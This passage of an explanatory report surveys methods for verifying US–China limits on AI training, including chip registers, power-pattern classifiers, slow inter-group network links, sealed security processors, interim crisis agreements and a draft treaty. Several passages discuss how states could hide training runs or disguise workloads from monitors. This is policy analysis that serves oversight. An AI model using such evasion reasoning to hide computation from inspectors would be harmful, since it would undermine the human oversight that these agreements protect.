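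| Slow network links between groups of chips | Under 1 year |
| Joint monitoring of what enters and leaves a data centre | Under 2 years |
| Power and network patterns that identify approved work | Under 2 years |
| Re-running parts of a declared training run | 1–5 years |
| Chips that report their own location | 2–4 years |
| Sealed security processors attached to chips | 2–5 years |

They had low confidence in most of these figures and called their assumptions "very optimistic". They assumed that governments would respond as forcefully as the United States did after the 11 September 2001 attacks. The estimates date from November 2024, but the two years since then count as development time only for methods that somebody has been building.

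Satellite images can show a large data centre being built, and infrared images can show that it is running because it gives off heat all day, but neither can show what the chips inside are doing. Scher and Thiergart's rule of thumb is that a thousand H100s use about a megawatt, so the 29,000-chip run would draw roughly 29 megawatts. That is hard to hide completely, but the world has tens of thousands of data centres, and most contain few AI chips or none.

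Power and network data give a better idea of what a data centre is running. Ansari cites classifiers that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy when the data centre cooperated. If such a classifier missed 5% of training runs and wrongly flagged 5% of other jobs, then in a set of 1,000 jobs that included 20 training runs, it would flag 19 training runs and 49 harmless jobs, so most of its alarms would be false. Nobody has systematically tested these classifiers against an operator who is trying to fool them, and Scher and Thiergart think a state could afford to disguise its work.

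A chip register would start with new chips, because fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced ones. Older chips are harder to register, because millions already exist and governments have never tracked them centrally. If a country owned three million H100s and its register covered 99% of them, the missing 30,000 would be enough for a training run of 10^26 operations in about 100 days. Satellites might find these chips if they were all in one place, where they would be most useful, but companies are getting better at spreading a training run over several sites.

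Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence work the verification methods closest to ready. If 200 people knew about a secret training run and each had an independent 1% chance of revealing it, the chance that at least one did so would be 87%. If the government cut each person's chance to 0.1% by choosing its staff carefully, that figure would fall to 18%. Nobody knows the true probabilities, so these programmes are useful, but an agreement cannot rely on them alone.

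Inspectors can count chips quickly. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates on-site inspection as an established method and suggests trying out such checks on exported chips first. A chip count does not reveal what the chips compute, but an operator can try to show that known, permitted work leaves too little chip time for a secret run. Over 100 days, 100,000 H100s can perform about 3.5 × 10^26 operations, so the operator would have to account for at least 71% of their time to rule out a hidden run of 10^26. For a million chips, the figure is 97%.

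Slow network links may be the most useful of the early methods. In a large training run, thousands of chips constantly exchange intermediate results, while answering users' questions takes only dozens or a few hundred closely connected chips at a time. Inspectors could have an operator divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips and allow only slow connections between the groups. This would hinder large training runs, but the chips could still generate text for customers. The inspectors would check cables and switches instead of secret code.

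Working alone, one such group of H100s would need 62 years to perform 10^26 operations but only about seven and a half months to perform 10^24, so the method is much stronger for a high threshold than for a low one. It would also interfere with services that produce video or images, because they send more data. It could fail if companies learned to train large models over slow connections, which many researchers are trying to do.

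### The methods that still need research

The inspected side would prefer to prove what its chips did without showing anyone its models. In one proposed method, a company saves regular snapshots of a training run, and a verifier reruns a few randomly chosen segments to see whether the results match. The verifier would do this in a small data centre that both governments trust not to leak the company's secrets. No rival governments have such a data centre yet, and building one could require new hardware.

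Another idea is to seal each AI chip in a box with a small security processor that counts or restricts what the chip does. Opening the box would disable the chip. Each government would have to be sure that the other had not tampered with the design, as with a device that identifies warheads. Engineers could also build the counters into the chips themselves. Ansari describes one design that would take up less than 1% of the space on an H100. The H100 already has counters of this kind, but Nvidia designed them to help programmers find faults, and the chip's owner can get at them through its software.

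Published time estimates for these devices differ a lot. Scher and Thiergart thought sealed processors could be ready in two to five years, partly because inspectors could attach them to existing chips. Ansari relies on an earlier estimate that counters inside new chips would take 18 months to four years to develop, plus four more years until enough of the new chips are in use, or five and a half to eight years in total. Ansari compared 20 hardware methods and found that the ones a treaty would need most were the least developed.

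Baker and colleagues mention a pilot in which Britain's AI Security Institute ran confidential safety tests with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit organisation, using chips that keep data encrypted while they process it. The pilot tested a known model, which is a different problem from finding an undeclared training run, and the hardware was probably not secure enough to resist a hostile state.

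*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the data that passes through a cluster's network, so neither side has to trust the other's chips. This would provide evidence only about declared clusters. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (November 2026), Dean and Larsen propose that companies log every job and publish the share of their computation that goes into making models more capable. In their example, pacing cuts that share from 66% to 20%. They think the basic version would be too easy to cheat, but that extra audits could keep the error to about 6%.

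An audit with a 6% error could support an agreement on how companies divide up their computation, such as one that requires a company to cut its research by two-thirds. The same audit could be too weak for an agreement that forbids any undeclared run, because 6% of 480,000 H100s is enough for 10^26 operations in 100 days.

David (in Somerville) (2026), a blogger who disclaims any expertise, concluded on 1 December in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* that the technical tools were still not ready. A treaty that paused training today would probably mean switching data centres off and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would let the data centres switch back on. A week earlier, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) had also called for more research and testing in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a paper with both Western and Chinese authors.

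### Preparing for a crisis or for a treaty

The essay *The Scramble* (September 2026) argues that much current research has the wrong priorities. It predicts that serious AI talks will resemble the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962, when John F. Kennedy and about fifteen advisers had thirteen days. A frightened president would have two to four weeks to get a deal. The deal would be an interim agreement lasting about three months, with strict rules for the few data centres large enough to train a model that could improve itself. Governments would check compliance with the tools they already trust, such as spies, satellites and inspectors.

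During those three months, governments would spend heavily on verification. Fewer than 100 people now work seriously on it full-time, and the author would not be surprised if the number then grew a hundredfold or a thousandfold. Advanced hardware and cryptographic proofs could wait until then. For now, the essay recommends inspection procedures, chip accounting, satellite monitoring and a memo on what the president should ask for.

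Short agreements need less verification. Suppose a country hid 3,000 H100s from inspectors. In three months the chips could perform about 9 × 10^24 operations, less than a tenth of the 10^26 threshold. In three years they could exceed it, and by then better algorithms would let each operation accomplish about 27 times as much. The same gap in the chip register could therefore ruin a permanent agreement while hardly affecting an interim one.

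In 1962, Cuba refused to admit inspectors, so American ships and aircraft checked the withdrawal by looking at missiles on the decks of departing Soviet freighters. These existing tools worked because missiles are large and easy to recognise. The comparison with AI is weak here because, from the air, a data centre training a forbidden model looks the same as one answering customers' questions. Unless inspectors could get inside, an interim agreement would probably have to shut the largest data centres completely, and businesses that depend on them would press both governments to end the agreement.

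Others want the slow research to start now. Scher and Thiergart's list of projects that need an early start includes sealed processors, mutually trusted data centres and chips that can run models but not train them. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends a dedicated verification project within any government-run AI programme. Ansari adds that the hardware can be changed everywhere because a few companies still control advanced chipmaking, but that their control may not last much longer than the research would take.

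More money can shorten some of this work, but factories still need time to make new chips, and hostile experts need time to look for flaws in them. If sealed processors take two years even with unlimited funding, it would take eight consecutive three-month agreements to cover the wait. It would be sensible to put most of today's few specialists on the tools needed in the first months and keep small teams on the hardware that takes longest to develop. Governments could afford both, since verification research costs very little compared with AI development.

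Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute think an agreement should go much further. Their draft treaty, for a coalition led by the United States and China, would stop progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. Outside monitored sites, nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) together.

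Sixteen H100s would take about five years to perform 10^24 operations, so the limit on chips would make the ban hard to break in an ordinary office. But they could perform 10^22 in 18 days, so the limit would do much less to enforce the rule on approval. Some openly released models already exceed the ban's ceiling. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations, and training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24. Because the ban applies only to new training, both could stay in use, but nobody could train another model on that scale.

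The draft also restricts research on algorithms. Without this restriction, if better algorithms cut the computation needed to a third each year, a training run of 10^22 operations could match today's runs of 10^24 in a little over four years. Inspectors would interview researchers, protect whistleblowers and look for unapproved methods in the training they monitor. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) explains that this last check might work because a group that developed a forbidden method on a few hidden chips would be tempted to use it on a large monitored cluster, where inspectors could notice it.

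The paper acknowledges that neither government currently wants such a treaty, that the United States would give up its lead under it, and that an authoritarian government could abuse the monitoring. It therefore proposes starting with transparency measures and adding limits later. The treaty is also meant to take effect before AI can do much of the work of AI research. If the employees who signed the July pacing letter are right that companies are close to fully automating that work, limits on new training would no longer be enough. Inspectors would also have to monitor how companies use the models they already have, which the draft does not cover.

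### How better monitoring can make agreement harder

Verification always reveals some information that a rival could exploit. Daley argues that AI could make this problem self-reinforcing. Records showing whether a company has started a large training run may also show how often it experiments, how reliable its chips are and how quickly the country could mobilise its computing power. AI systems are good at drawing such conclusions from fragmentary data, and a rival could store the records and analyse them again in five years with a better system.

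Better monitoring technology can prevent an agreement. Suppose Washington needs power readings from Chinese data centres at least once a week, and Beijing is willing to supply them every day. New software then lets American analysts detect a training run from monthly readings, but it could also reveal Chinese laboratories' research schedules from anything more frequent than quarterly readings. Beijing would then offer only quarterly readings, which are too infrequent for Washington to detect a training run.

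Domestic politics can make matters worse. If Beijing releases less data, Washington is less certain about compliance, and American opponents of the agreement can present every remaining doubt as proof that the agreement is unverifiable. The administration then asks for more access, which makes Beijing more worried about spying. Better instruments will not settle the argument, because officials still have to decide how much doubt is acceptable.

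Daley calls his first remedy filterability. The monitoring system should separate the answer about compliance from everything else, and the inspected country should be able to check what the other side collected and kept. Engineers would test how much a series of harmless-looking answers reveals when combined. Researchers have measured and reduced such leaks in six small verification tasks, but Daley thinks no one has shown that this can be done for a whole agreement against a hostile state.

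Daley's second remedy is to have independent experts test the doubts before the talks reach a critical stage. They would study how a country might cheat and publish how likely monitors would be to notice, without publishing instructions for cheating. A senator could still reject the agreement, but would find it harder to keep inventing new technical objections. Daley also wants early joint testing, modeled on the work of the Geneva seismologists but much faster.

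Daley's problem will be worse for some verification methods than for others. Seismic stations reveal little about a country except its earthquakes and explosions, which helps explain why governments could accept more of them as the science improved. Detailed records of what AI chips compute would reveal a great deal. A rule about network cables falls in between, because an inspector can see that a cable is missing without learning anything about the model. Negotiators could avoid much of the problem by choosing limits that need little data to verify, even if those limits are cruder.

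### What could be verified, and how soon

The timings below assume that both governments want an agreement and admit inspectors.

| How soon | What the two sides could verify | How |
|---|---|---|
| Within weeks | That a short list of the largest known data centres has shut down | Power readings, satellites, visitors on site |
| One to two years | That large declared data centres are serving customers and not carrying out a run of 10^26 operations | Chip counts, slow network links, cameras, monitored entrances |
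| Not yet | That nobody in the country is secretly performing a run of 10^24 operations | A nearly complete chip register and secure hardware |
| Not yet | What busy chips are computing, without exposing secrets | Trusted data centres, sealed processors |
| Not yet | That companies have stopped certain research, or that a model will behave safely | No reliable method |

The last row is the least likely to have a quick technical solution. Fujimoto and Benz, who work at an American national laboratory, point out in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that any trained expert can check. No comparable measurement shows in advance whether an AI system will do harm.

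Washington and Beijing could start declaring their training runs to each other almost immediately, but for the first year or so neither could be confident that the other's list was complete. That uncertainty might be acceptable in an exchange of warnings, because a country that left out a run would gain only the chance to surprise the other. It would be much riskier under a ban, because the side that kept its promise could fall behind. Even the measures in the first row depend on having people ready to send. After the INF Treaty, the United States took almost seven months to get people ready, even with experienced officers to draw on.
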